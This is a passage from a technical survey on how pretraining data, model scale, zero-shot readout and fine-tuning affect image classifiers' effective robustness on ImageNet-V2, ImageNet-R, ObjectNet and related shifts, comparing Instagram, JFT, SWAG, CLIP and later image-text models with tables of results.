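Most models in the testbed differ in both architecture and training data, but the smallest of the four Instagram networks can be compared with a model of the same architecture trained only on ImageNet. The ImageNet-only model scores 79.3% on ImageNet and has an effective robustness of −0.34 points on ImageNet-V2, while the Instagram model scores 82.7% and has an effective robustness of +1.59 points. From these figures, we can estimate that Instagram pretraining raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by nearly 6 points. Based on Recht and colleagues' linear fit, 3.8 of those points are expected from the higher ImageNet accuracy, and the other 1.9, about a third of the improvement, are added effective robustness.

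Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared the same pair on altered images. ("WSL" stands for weakly supervised learning, meaning learning from noisy labels such as hashtags.) The main measure was the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, which expresses a network's errors as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, a much older network. Instagram data lowered it from 66.6 to 51.7, and the largest Instagram network reached 45.7. A relative version of the measure, which counts only the errors that the corruptions add, fell from 91.1 to 65.6. The extra data therefore made the network less sensitive to corruptions, beyond any general reduction in errors, although corruption results are a poor guide to natural shifts.

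Orhan then tested whether the networks recognise objects more like people do, using 1,201 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. It rose from 25.9% to 39.1% with Instagram data and was 42.8% for the largest network, but people score 95.9%. Orhan concluded that more training data alone was unlikely to fix the problem.

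Much of the Instagram networks' apparent lead on ImageNet-A comes from the way the dataset was built, since any model better than ResNet-50 improves quickly on it. It is fairer to compare two models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) lists an Instagram ResNeXt with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 61.0% on ImageNet-A. EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, has 85.5% and 49.6%. ImageNet accuracy can't explain this 11-point gap on ImageNet-A, although the two networks also differ in architecture and image resolution.

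Xie and colleagues' own method, Noisy Student, is an especially useful case because it separates JFT's images from its labels. It works as follows:

1. A teacher network learns from ImageNet's labelled images.
2. The teacher assigns each JFT image a probability for every ImageNet class. JFT's own labels play no part.
3. A student network, at least as large as the teacher, learns from ImageNet and from the JFT images with the teacher's labels. The teacher sees clean images, while the student has to reproduce the labels from distorted ones, with parts of its own network randomly switched off.
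4. The student becomes the new teacher, and the process starts again. The final model took three rounds.

The researchers used only part of JFT. They ran a small ImageNet classifier over the collection, kept images to which it assigned a class with more than 30% confidence, and took up to 130,000 per class, repeating some images where a class had fewer. This left 81 million different images, all of which resembled ImageNet's classes at least somewhat, as measured by the classifier.

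Noisy Student raised EfficientNet-L2's accuracy from 85.5% to 88.4% on ImageNet and from 49.6% to 83.7% on ImageNet-A. Not all of the ImageNet-A gain is effective robustness. If each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A, as Taori and colleagues found, the 2.9-point ImageNet gain would account for at least 23 of the 34 points gained on ImageNet-A. This estimate is rough because their rule uses ImageNet accuracy on only the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, while the ImageNet accuracies here cover all 1,000. On ImageNet-V2, where the baseline is clearer, Noisy Student's effective robustness is 1.11 points, as shown in the table above.

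Every label in Noisy Student's training derives from ImageNet, so neither captions nor a richer list of classes can explain its gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. The remaining possible explanations are the new images and the distortions used in training the student. The distortions alone seem to do little on ImageNet-V2, since a smaller EfficientNet trained on ImageNet with the same kind of augmentation has an effective robustness of just 0.11 points. The new images are the better explanation, though a student trained the same way on ImageNet alone would be a stricter control.

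### Why more data does not always help

The ResNet-101 trained on all 300 million JFT images with their labels had slightly negative effective robustness, which is evidence against the idea that new images produce robustness. Taori and colleagues suggested that the diversity or quality of the labels might matter, and ran two experiments on the role of quantity. In one, they trained networks on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 or 1/32 of ImageNet's images. In the other, they trained networks on all the images from 500, 250 or 125 classes and tested every network on the same 125 classes. Both reductions lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

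These experiments show that more of the same kind of data doesn't improve robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet. They cannot show what happens with hundreds of millions of images from other sources. Taori and colleagues also note that extra data might affect robustness only once accuracy on the original distribution has nearly levelled off, an effect that the smaller training sets would not reveal.

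The BiT networks in the table fit the first conclusion well. BiT (Big Transfer) is a family of Google ResNets. These versions were trained on about ten times as many images as an ordinary ImageNet model, with far more classes, but all the images came from the same collection effort as ImageNet's. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, none had positive effective robustness. The Instagram networks and Noisy Student were trained with roughly ImageNet's classes but on images from other sources, and they did better. This suggests that a new source of images matters more than additional classes, although the ResNet-152 with 11,000 classes doesn't fit the pattern neatly.

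The JFT ResNet-101 remains an exception, possibly because of how it was trained. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it for 4 million steps of 32 images, or about 100 passes through ImageNet, compared with about 125 passes for the entire training of their ordinary ImageNet network. That much fine-tuning could easily overwrite what the network had learned from JFT. The pretraining also seems to have had limited effect, since it raised ImageNet accuracy only from 77.5% to 79.2%. Sun and colleagues stopped pretraining after four passes through JFT for lack of time, and they found on another task that a larger network benefited more from the same data. Long fine-tuning can't fully explain weak results, however, because the BiT recipe fine-tunes for only about eight passes.

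Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied data, model size and training length separately. They pretrained a ResNet-50 and a deeper network three times as wide on subsets of the full ImageNet and of JFT, each of 1.28 million to 13 million images, then briefly fine-tuned each model on ImageNet in the same way. For the larger network, moving from the smallest subset and shortest training to the largest and longest cut the error on most of the shifted tests by 20 to 30%. Replacing the small network with the large one cut it by 5 to 20%. But very long training on the full-ImageNet subsets made results worse, probably through overfitting, unless the network had all 13 million images.

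These reductions in error would look impressive even without any gain in effective robustness. Suppose an ordinary model improves from 76% to 82% on ImageNet. On Recht and colleagues' line, its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 would rise from about 64% to 71%, which cuts the error there by 19%, while its effective robustness would stay at zero. Djolonga and colleagues said that scale disproportionately improved accuracy under shift, but they didn't report the distance from a baseline.

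A separate analysis of 39 existing models gives some support to that claim. Djolonga and colleagues predicted each robustness score from ImageNet accuracy and examined the residuals. The residuals shared one statistically significant pattern, so models that scored higher than predicted on one test tended to do so on others. This suggests that robustness depends on more than ImageNet accuracy.

They also investigated why scale helps. Their synthetic test set, SI-Score, consists of objects pasted onto plain natural backgrounds, with the object's size, position and rotation varied one at a time. As pretraining data grew, accuracy varied less with all three. It improved more for objects near the edge of the image than for those in the middle, and more for objects covering 10 to 20% of the image than for large ones. These changes could plausibly help on ObjectNet, whose photographers deliberately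 rotated objects and varied the viewpoint.

Djolonga and colleagues found that testing a network at a different image resolution, or briefly fine-tuning it at that resolution, considerably changed its accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, often while affecting ImageNet accuracy only marginally. Two papers that prepare their images differently can therefore report different robustness for the same backbone.

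### Transformers trained on billions of JFT images

The convolutional networks discussed so far have at most about 900 million parameters. Google then trained much larger vision transformers on expanded versions of JFT. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) introduced ViT-G/14, which has nearly 2 billion parameters and reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. With only ten labelled images per class, it reached 84.86%, close to the best networks trained only on the full ImageNet training set. Two larger models followed, ViT-e with 3.9 billion parameters and ViT-22B with 22 billion.

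*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes the training of ViT-22B and compares all three. JFT had grown from 300 million images to about 3 billion (JFT-3B) and then to about 4 billion, and a partly automatic process assigned the images labels from a set of 30,000. As in 2017, the model learned to predict labels, without using text. ViT-22B made about three passes through the collection.

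The table shows their results with a linear probe on a frozen backbone at a resolution of 224 pixels, and with full fine-tuning on ImageNet at 518 or 560 pixels.

| Backbone and readout | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, linear probe | 80.2 | 69.6 | 46.0 | 75.0 | 31.2 |
| ViT-L/16, linear probe | 86.7 | 78.6 | 63.8 | 89.9 | 68.0 |
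| ViT-G/14, linear probe | 89.0 | 81.3 | 69.6 | 91.7 | 78.8 |
| ViT-e, linear probe | 89.3 | 82.5 | 71.5 | 94.3 | 81.6 |
| ViT-22B, linear probe | 89.5 | 83.2 | 74.3 | 94.3 | 83.8 |
| ViT-G/14, fine-tuned | 90.3 | 83.5 | 69.1 | 94.2 | 87.0 |
| ViT-e, fine-tuned | 90.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| ViT-22B, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 84.7 | 76.7 | 95.1 | 89.1 |

These scores are very high, but Djolonga and colleagues conclude that accuracy under shift mostly rose in line with accuracy on ImageNet. They plot the relationship but don't report effective robustness as a number, so we have to estimate it. On ImageNet-V2, the fine-tuned ViT-22B loses 6.0 points. If we extend the baseline of Taori and colleagues to an ImageNet accuracy of 90.6%, an ordinary model should lose around 7.5 points, so ViT-22B's effective robustness is roughly 1.5 points. The estimate for the linear probe is about the same.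 Both estimates are uncertain because no ordinary ImageNet model in the testbed reached 85%. Taken at face value, they mean that the largest JFT transformer is about as robust on ImageNet-V2 as the Instagram ResNeXts of 2018, despite being far more accurate.

The advantage is much larger on renditions, and even the smallest transformer has it. ViT-B/32 with a linear probe scores 75.0% on ImageNet-R. The best model without extra data in Taori and colleagues' testbed scored 57.8%, although the testbed included ImageNet-only networks with 85% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for ViT-B/32. The shift to renditions barely affects ViT-22B. Its accuracy would drop by less than 5 points even if it classified ordinary photos of the same 200 classes perfectly. These results show that a model can reach high accuracy on renditions without learning from captions, and even after training on ImageNet.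 They don't show that the models can handle unfamiliar styles, because JFT comes from all over the web and probably contains many drawings and paintings.

ObjectNet provides the clearest sign of a gain beyond accuracy. The fine-tuned ViT-22B is slightly less accurate than the fine-tuned ViT-e on ImageNet but scores 4.2 points higher on ObjectNet. Any baseline that depends only on ImageNet accuracy would give the two models almost the same expected score, so the difference is a gain in effective robustness whichever baseline is used. Both backbones had the same training data, so model size is the most likely cause. If so, varied training images cannot be the only source of robustness.

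A less flattering interpretation is that ImageNet accuracy may no longer reflect improvements at this level, since some of its labels are wrong or name only one of several objects in the picture. A better model would then score higher on ObjectNet but about the same on ImageNet. Djolonga and colleagues also report accuracy on ReaL, a relabelled version of the ImageNet validation set that corrects many of these faults. With linear probes, ReaL accuracy rises only from 90.7% for ViT-e to 90.9% for ViT-22B, while ObjectNet accuracy rises by 2.8 points. The ObjectNet gain is therefore still larger after relabelling, but ReaL accuracy may also be close to its ceiling.

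Comparing ViT-G's two readouts gives a hint of how fitting to ImageNet affects the model. Fine-tuning at a higher resolution raised its accuracy by 1.4 points on ImageNet and 8 points on ImageNet-A, but lowered it by 0.4 points on ObjectNet. The higher resolution may account for much of the ImageNet-A gain, since Djolonga and colleagues saw such effects in their 2020 experiments. The table therefore can't separate the effect of ImageNet training from that of resolution.

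After fine-tuning on ImageNet at 384 pixels, ViT-22B had a shape bias of 87%, twice that of the largest Instagram network and not far from the human level. As Orhan reported, training on a billion hashtagged photos did not remove the preference for texture, but ViT-22B, also a classifier, overcame most of it without learning from captions. The reason for the improvement is unclear, because ViT-22B differs from the Instagram network in architecture and has about 26 times as many parameters and several times as many training images.

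All the results above come from models fitted to ImageNet and may understate how much robustness the pretraining provides. When Djolonga and colleagues applied the same JFT transformers to ImageNet without training them on it, the models were less accurate but had higher effective robustness.

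## The same kinds of classifier tested without ImageNet training

JFT and hashtag classifiers can classify ImageNet's photos using only the labels they were trained on. Used this way, they resemble zero-shot CLIP in that they were trained on varied images and not fitted to ImageNet, but they learned from labels instead of captions.

### From JFT labels and hashtags to ImageNet classes

Zero-shot transfer with a label classifier takes four steps:

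1. The network processes an ImageNet photo and, through its original output layer, gives a score to each of its own labels.
2. A class map, prepared in advance, lists which of those labels correspond to each ImageNet class. Labels without a counterpart drop out.
3. Where several labels correspond to one class, a simple rule such as the sum or the maximum combines their scores.
4. The class with the highest combined score is the prediction.

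Like CLIP, a label classifier scores each class by how well the image's features match a vector that stands for the class. CLIP's text encoder computes that vector from the class name, while a label classifier learns it during pretraining as the output weights for that label.

People have matched JFT's labels to ImageNet's by hand. The mapping in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* covers 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A classifier that uses it gets every image of the other 27 classes wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 97.3%.

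Hashtags need a more elaborate mapping to ImageNet's classes. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (Singh, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) presented SWAG, a family of Meta networks trained to predict about 27,000 hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram photos. Both the hashtags and ImageNet's classes correspond to entries in WordNet, so the researchers linked each class to the hashtags closest to it in WordNet's hierarchy. The mapping is many-to-many. The entry for porcupines and hedgehogs matches both #porcupine and #hedgehog, while #crane matches two ImageNet classes, the bird and the machine. A network can't use that hashtag to indicate which kind of crane is in a photo, even if it recognises both perfectly.

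Singh and colleagues tried three rules for combining the scores and kept the most accurate one for each model. Making that choice requires labelled images, so the test is not quite zero-shot.

### JFT classifiers against CLIP

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, applied a class map to a BiT network trained on JFT. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below the best zero-shot CLIP model's, but the two had the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. They concluded that zero-shot evaluation plays a significant role in CLIP's result.

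Larger JFT models narrow the difference in accuracy. The table compares two CLIP models with two of these JFT models, a ViT-H/14 trained on JFT-300M and ViT-e, the 3.9-billion-parameter transformer whose fine-tuned scores appear in the previous section. We calculated the effective robustness values from the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, with a = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896.

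| Zero-shot model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | 68.3 | 61.9 | +6.5 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| JFT ViT-H/14, 224 pixels | 72.9 | 66.1 | +5.7 | 85.9 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 58.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.2 | 70.1 | +5.9 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 |
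| JFT ViT-e, 224 pixels | 76.7 | 71.0 | +6.2 | 90.6 | – | 64.4 | 75.3 |

The 27 unmapped classes slightly inflate ViT-H's effective robustness. Without them, it is about 5.2 points instead of 5.7, which is still close to CLIP's.

ViT-e is the better match for the larger CLIP model because their ImageNet scores differ by only half a point. ViT-e scores higher on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, but 2 points lower on ImageNet-A and nearly 6 lower on ObjectNet. ViT-H shows a similar pattern. Linear interpolation between the two CLIP models at ViT-H's ImageNet accuracy gives about 84% on ImageNet-R, 55% on ImageNet-Sketch, 63% on ObjectNet and 66% on ImageNet-A. ViT-H scores about 2 points higher than this on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, 4 lower on ObjectNet and 7 lower on ImageNet-A.

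Image resolution may explain part of the shortfall, because it affects accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and the larger CLIP model used 336-pixel images. In other respects the comparison favours ViT-e, which has more than ten times as many parameters as CLIP's image encoder and was trained on billions of images, against CLIP's 400 million. Training on labels can therefore produce about as much robustness as training on captions on most of these tests, but these results don't suggest that it can do so with as few parameters or images.

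### What happens as a classifier learns ImageNet

Andreassen and colleagues also measured how ImageNet training affects this robustness. They started from JFT-trained BiT backbones, trained a new ImageNet classifier on top, and tested it after every pass through the training images. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 began near zero, rose to a peak comparable to CLIP's, and then fell almost to zero, while accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 kept rising during the decline. A network of the same design trained from random weights showed no effective robustness at any stage, so being partway through training does not by itself make a classifier robust.

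In the BiT experiments, fine-tuning meant training only the final layer, with the pretrained backbone frozen. The features that supported high robustness at the peak were therefore still there at the end, and only the classifier's use of them had changed. In a separate experiment with six smaller networks, robustness rose and fell about the same whether the whole network or only the last layer was trained, so damage to the backbone can't be the main reason robustness fell.

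The peak is partly due to how effective robustness is measured. A model with no accuracy gap, the best possible case, would have an effective robustness of 2.5 points at 10% ImageNet accuracy, 12.9 at 60% and 7.7 at 90%. Because this maximum rises and then falls as a model improves, any fairly robust model will show a similar peak. Andreassen and colleagues therefore also expressed effective robustness as a share of the maximum. On that scale, the peak disappears and effective robustness declines mostly steadily throughout training.

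By the end of training, the largest BiT model had lost its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, but it is consistent with the previous section's results, in which fitted JFT and Instagram models kept a large advantage on renditions and a small one on new photos.

#### Model size and the amount of JFT data

Larger BiT networks reached higher peaks on ImageNet-V2. To test the effect of the amount of pretraining data, Andreassen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set made by the same process. They took BiT networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT and trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. The peak rose with the amount of JFT data and levelled off at around 32 million images. They suspect it levelled off because every network had the same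 number of pretraining steps, which were too few to benefit from the larger fractions.

For the two larger network sizes, pretraining on JFT gave the highest peak robustness, followed by the full ImageNet and then the 1,000-class version. A network trained on the full ImageNet and then on the 1,000-class version peaked about a point lower than one that skipped the second step. Narrowing the training data reduced robustness somewhat, even though the final task was CIFAR-10, not ImageNet.

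The effect of JFT's size is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding that a larger random sample of the same data leaves CLIP's effective robustness unchanged. However, the JFT experiment records the highest effective robustness reached during later training, while Fang and colleagues compare finished zero-shot models.

#### Images that no other model classified correctly

Robust models also make different mistakes from ordinary ones. Of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 4.8% were misclassified by every ordinary model in the researchers' collection. The best JFT-trained BiT model, stopped at its peak, classified 237 of these (10%) correctly, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. The 237 images belong to 198 classes, with at most three from any one class, and the researchers found no pattern when they looked through them all.

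These images make up only about half a percent of the validation set, and some may have several reasonable labels, so a model that labels images differently would sometimes match the official one. But the result is informative because ordinary ImageNet models tend to agree on which images are hard. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining changes which images are hard for a network. This effect is at least as strong in a label classifier as in CLIP.

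Once fully trained on ImageNet, the BiT model made errors much like those of ordinary models. CLIP's errors remained somewhat more unusual, even though its effective robustness had fallen to zero. The researchers think language or the contrastive objective may be responsible, and they also list CLIP's training data as a possible cause.

#### Attempts to keep the robustness

None of the remedies tested worked. Continuing to show a network its old training images while it learned CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy on the old task at 63% instead of 39%, but didn't preserve its effective robustness. Starting from the pretrained output layer, penalising large changes to it, and varying the difficulty of the training images also failed.

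Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models helps here, as it does for CLIP. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* includes a test on the JFT-trained ViT-H. A mixture with 80% of the weight on the fine-tuned model scored 85.2% on ImageNet, compared with 85.4% for the fine-tuned model alone. On the five ImageNet variants, the mixture averaged 2.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model. The method needs a usable zero-shot classifier to start from, which a class map can supply without a text encoder.

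### Hashtag classifiers and Platt scaling

The largest SWAG network, RegNetY 128GF, is a convolutional network with 645 million parameters. Without training on ImageNet, it scored 75.3% on ImageNet and 71.1% on ImageNet-V2, a drop of 4.2 points. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 76.2% and 70.1%, a drop of 6.1 points. An ordinary model with SWAG's ImageNet accuracy would drop about 12 points. Taken at face value, these results show that SWAG, a hashtag classifier, is more robust than CLIP on this test.

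These scores depend on a correction called Platt scaling. Because hashtags differ so much in popularity, the network has learned to expect some labels far more often than others. ImageNet's test set has the same number of images in every class. Singh and colleagues corrected for the mismatch by adjusting the vector of class probabilities p:

p′ = softmax(w · p + b)

Here w and b contain one multiplier and one offset per class, and the softmax function turns the results back into probabilities. The researchers chose w and b to spread the predictions over the whole test set as evenly as possible across the classes. They did not use the test labels, but they used all the test images at once and the knowledge that the classes are equally common. CLIP classifies each photo separately and has neither advantage. Fitting the correction on each test set also lets the model adapt a little to the shift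 the test is meant to measure.

The table shows each score with Platt scaling and then without it. The effective robustness values are again our calculations from the fitted baseline.

| SWAG model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY 128GF | 75.3 / 65.1 | 71.1 / 60.2 | +7.9 / +8.1 | 64.3 / 54.2 |
| RegNetY 32GF | 73.6 / 62.2 | 69.1 / 57.3 | +7.9 / +8.1 | 49.9 / 59.1 |
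| RegNetY 16GF | 72.5 / 60.7 | 67.9 / 55.6 | +7.9 / +7.8 | 45.1 / 54.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 72.3 / 62.8 | 66.5 / 57.7 | +6.7 / +7.9 | 60.0 / 52.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 71.6 / 62.1 | 65.7 / 56.3 | +6.7 / +7.2 | 57.3 / 51.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.7 / 58.4 | 61.9 / 52.3 | +7.1 / +6.7 | 43.0 / 48.9 |

Platt scaling raises SWAG's zero-shot accuracy by about 10 points on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and without it SWAG is much less accurate than CLIP. But the scaling hardly changes SWAG's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. All six models stay above CLIP's 5.9 points with or without it, so Platt scaling is not the reason they exceed CLIP on this measure.

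Singh and colleagues describe their comparison of CLIP and SWAG as one between whole systems. The two differ in their use of captions, but also in their training images, network design, image resolution and prediction method. Researchers outside Meta can't easily refine the test because Meta published the backbones but withheld the layer that predicts hashtags, out of concern about harmful associations.

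### The ObjectNet gap

CLIP appears far more robust on ObjectNet. It scores 72.3%, only 3.9 points below its ImageNet score, while RegNetY 128GF scores 64.3%, a fall of 11.0 points. These differences don't properly measure the drop, because the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes and the ObjectNet scores cover only the 113 shared ones. If a model scored 75% on all of ImageNet but 85% on its photos of those 113 classes, its true drop on ObjectNet would be 10 points larger than the difference between its ImageNet and ObjectNet scores. Andreassen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating ImageNet accuracy on the shared classes only, but no such figure is available for SWAG.

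The 8-point difference between the two ObjectNet scores doesn't depend on the reference, but part of it comes from wording. CLIP scores 72.3% with ObjectNet's own class names and 70.0% with ImageNet's, which cuts its lead to under 6 points. Radford and colleagues found more generally that CLIP was more robust when they wrote class names for each dataset than when they used one fixed ImageNet classifier and pooled its predictions for similar classes. A text encoder can use better class names in a way that a classifier with a fixed list of hashtags can't. This is a real benefit of language, but it comes from the readout and provides little evidence about whether captions taught the backbone better features.

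Platt scaling makes SWAG's ObjectNet scores hard to interpret. It adds 10 points for the largest RegNetY but subtracts 9 to 10 from the two smaller ones. Without scaling, the 32GF model reaches 59.1%, 5 points above the largest model, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Scaling forces predictions to be spread evenly across classes, which would reduce accuracy if ObjectNet's classes differ in size, but that can't explain why it helps the largest model so much. Because the scores change this much with the readout, ObjectNet supports only the loose conclusion that every SWAG model scores below CLIP ViT-L/14, with or without scaling. The JFT classifiers also fall short of CLIP on ObjectNet, without any Platt scaling, which makes it more likely that SWAG's deficit is real.

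### How much of the gain comes from lost accuracy

A faulty class map could also inflate effective robustness, much as mixing random guesses into a model's answers does. Andreassen and colleagues note that mixing in the answers of a weaker ordinary model has the same effect. If #crane covers both the bird and the machine, the classifier misclassifies easy and hard photos of cranes alike. An ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy makes its errors mostly on hard photos, so its accuracy falls more when the test gets harder.

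To estimate how large this effect might be, we can take the version of each model that was fitted to ImageNet and delete its correct answers at random until its ImageNet accuracy equals the zero-shot score. The table compares the resulting ImageNet-V2 accuracy with the zero-shot model's actual accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The fitted versions are fully fine-tuned for the label-trained models and use a linear classifier for CLIP.

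| Model | Zero-shot ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 expected from random deletion | Actual ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.2 | 67.7 | 70.1 |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | 72.9 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| SWAG RegNetY 128GF, scaled | 75.3 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| SWAG RegNetY 128GF, unscaled | 65.1 | 59.3 | 60.2 |

Random deletion reproduces all of ViT-H's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, about 60% of CLIP's and between 70% and 90% of SWAG's. This estimate is deliberately harsh because it assumes that every answer a model gains from fitting is one that the zero-shot readout had lost at random. Even so, it shows that equal effective robustness at 72% or 76% accuracy is weaker evidence of equally good features than it first appears. After accounting for random deletion, CLIP is also about 2 points ahead of the JFT model, a difference that ordinary effective robustness doesn't show.

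The same explanation works less well for larger shifts. On ImageNet-R, ViT-H scores 85.9% through the class map and 84.9% after fine-tuning, whereas random deletion would predict 72%. The map may suit ImageNet-R's 200 distinctive classes unusually well, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 13-point gap.

### What is left of the claims for language and for zero-shot use

These results contradict the strong claim that a model needs captions or a contrastive objective to reach CLIP's effective robustness. BiT, ViT-H, ViT-e and all the SWAG models were trained without either, and they match or exceed CLIP on ImageNet-V2. Where tested, the JFT models also do about as well as CLIP on renditions and sketches. The JFT models are more convincing evidence than the SWAG models because JFT has a fixed list of labels.

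Learning from text may still contribute something to robustness. Instagram photos generally have several hashtags, and hashtags that name both an animal and its surroundings give some of the information that a caption would. Xue and colleagues argue that captions that mention the background stop a model from confusing it with the object, and this could apply in part to such hashtags. It applies less to JFT-300M, which averages only about 1.25 labels per image. CLIP's lead on ObjectNet could also reflect something it learned from text.

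Fitting a classifier to ImageNet greatly reduces its measured effective robustness, whatever the pretraining. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness falls from 5.9 points zero-shot to 0.1 after fitting for CLIP, from 7.9 to 0.7 for SWAG, and from 5.2 to 0.7 for ViT-H when we leave out its unmapped classes. Whether the classifier is zero-shot or fitted affects the score far more than whether the model was pretrained on labels or captions. Studies that compared zero-shot CLIP with fitted label classifiers therefore mostly measured the effect of ImageNet fitting.

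In practice, these label classifiers were still more accurate after fine-tuning than in zero-shot use. Fine-tuning raised SWAG's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 71.1% to 80.4% and ViT-H's average over the five variants from 65.3% to 69.8%. For CLIP, full fine-tuning lowered that average from 73.4% to 68.6%. One plausible reason for the difference is that a class map is a cruder way to get predictions from a model than a set of text prompts, so the label classifiers had more to gain from replacing it. LiT adds a text encoder to a label-trained backbone, so the backbone can be tested without a class map.

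## Image-text families after CLIP

CLIP's successors keep its paired image and text encoders but differ in training data, encoder size, the image encoder's pretraining, and the loss. If robustness depends mainly on one of these factors, changing that factor should change robustness. Most families changed several at once, so identifying the cause of a difference in scores requires comparing carefully matched models.

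### What each family changed

In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) at Google tested whether image-text training needs data as carefully selected as CLIP's, which OpenAI had collected with a list of search queries. They trained their model, ALIGN, on 1.8 billion web images with their alt-text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. They filtered the data lightly, for example by dropping any text shared by more than ten images. They trained the image encoder, a convolutional network called EfficientNet-L2, from scratch.

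*Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai et al., 2021) introduced BASIC, a larger version of ALIGN. It added 5 billion JFT images to ALIGN's image-text pairs and turned the images' labels into captions by joining the class names with "and". The image encoder first learned to predict JFT labels, then a text encoder learned to match the frozen image encoder, and finally both trained together at a low learning rate.

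*LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021), short for "locked-image tuning", stops after the second stage. It freezes a pretrained image backbone and trains only a text encoder, so the backbone learns nothing from captions.

The EVA-CLIP models, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, initialize their image encoders from EVA backbones, a step introduced in *EVA* (2022). An EVA backbone is trained on images with some patches hidden, to predict the features that an existing CLIP-style encoder computes for those patches. *EVA-CLIP* (2023) reports that this initialization improves zero-shot accuracy and makes training faster and more stable. In *EVA-CLIP-18B*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the process at a larger scale, using a CLIP model with a 4.4-billion-parameter image encoder to train a 17.5-billion-parameter backbone. This masked prediction differs from the image-only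 kind because the features to predict come from image-text training.

Google's SigLIP replaced CLIP's loss. Later, SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder changed both the training recipe and the data.

### Zero-shot scores

The table also includes two models that Sun and colleagues used for comparison. OpenCLIP-G/14 is a large open reproduction of CLIP, and DFN5B-CLIP-H/14 was trained on 5 billion image-text pairs that a filter selected from 43 billion. The SigLIP scores are the ones its developers reported, as listed by Sun and colleagues. The last column uses the ImageNet-V2 baseline from Andreassen and colleagues, as the previous section did for JFT and hashtag classifiers.

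| Model | Image encoder (parameters, earlier training) | Image-text pairs | Pixels | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | Effective robustness on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.3B, none | 400M | 336 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 77.2 | 72.3 | +5.9 |
| ALIGN | 0.5B, none | 1.8B | 289 | 76.4 | 70.1 | 92.2 | 64.8 | 75.8 | 72.2 | +5.7 |
| BASIC-L | 2.4B, JFT labels | 6.6B, mostly JFT | 224 | 85.7 | 80.6 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 85.6 | 82.3 | +4.4 |
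| LiT, private data | 1.0B, JFT labels, frozen | 4B | 288 | 85.2 | 79.8 | 94.9 | – | 81.8 | 82.5 | +4.3 |
| LiT, public data | 0.3B, full-ImageNet labels, frozen | 25M | 224 | 75.7 | 66.6 | 60.4 | – | 37.8 | 54.5 | +3.0 |
| OpenCLIP-G/14 | 1.8B, none | LAION-2B | 224 | 80.4 | 73.6 | 92.8 | 69.9 | 69.3 | 73.0 | +4.3 |
| DFN5B-CLIP-H/14 | 0.6B, none | 5B, filtered | 224 | 83.5 | 77.4 | 92.9 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 76.7 | +4.2 |
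| EVA-01-CLIP-g/14 | 1.0B, EVA | LAION-400M | 224 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 92.5 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 72.3 | +4.6 |
| EVA-01-CLIP-g/14+ | 1.0B, EVA | Merged-2B | 224 | 79.3 | 72.5 | 92.7 | 68.4 | 74.1 | 75.3 | +4.6 |
| EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ | 4.4B, EVA | LAION-2B | 224 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 94.7 | 72.2 | 82.1 | 79.6 | +4.3 |
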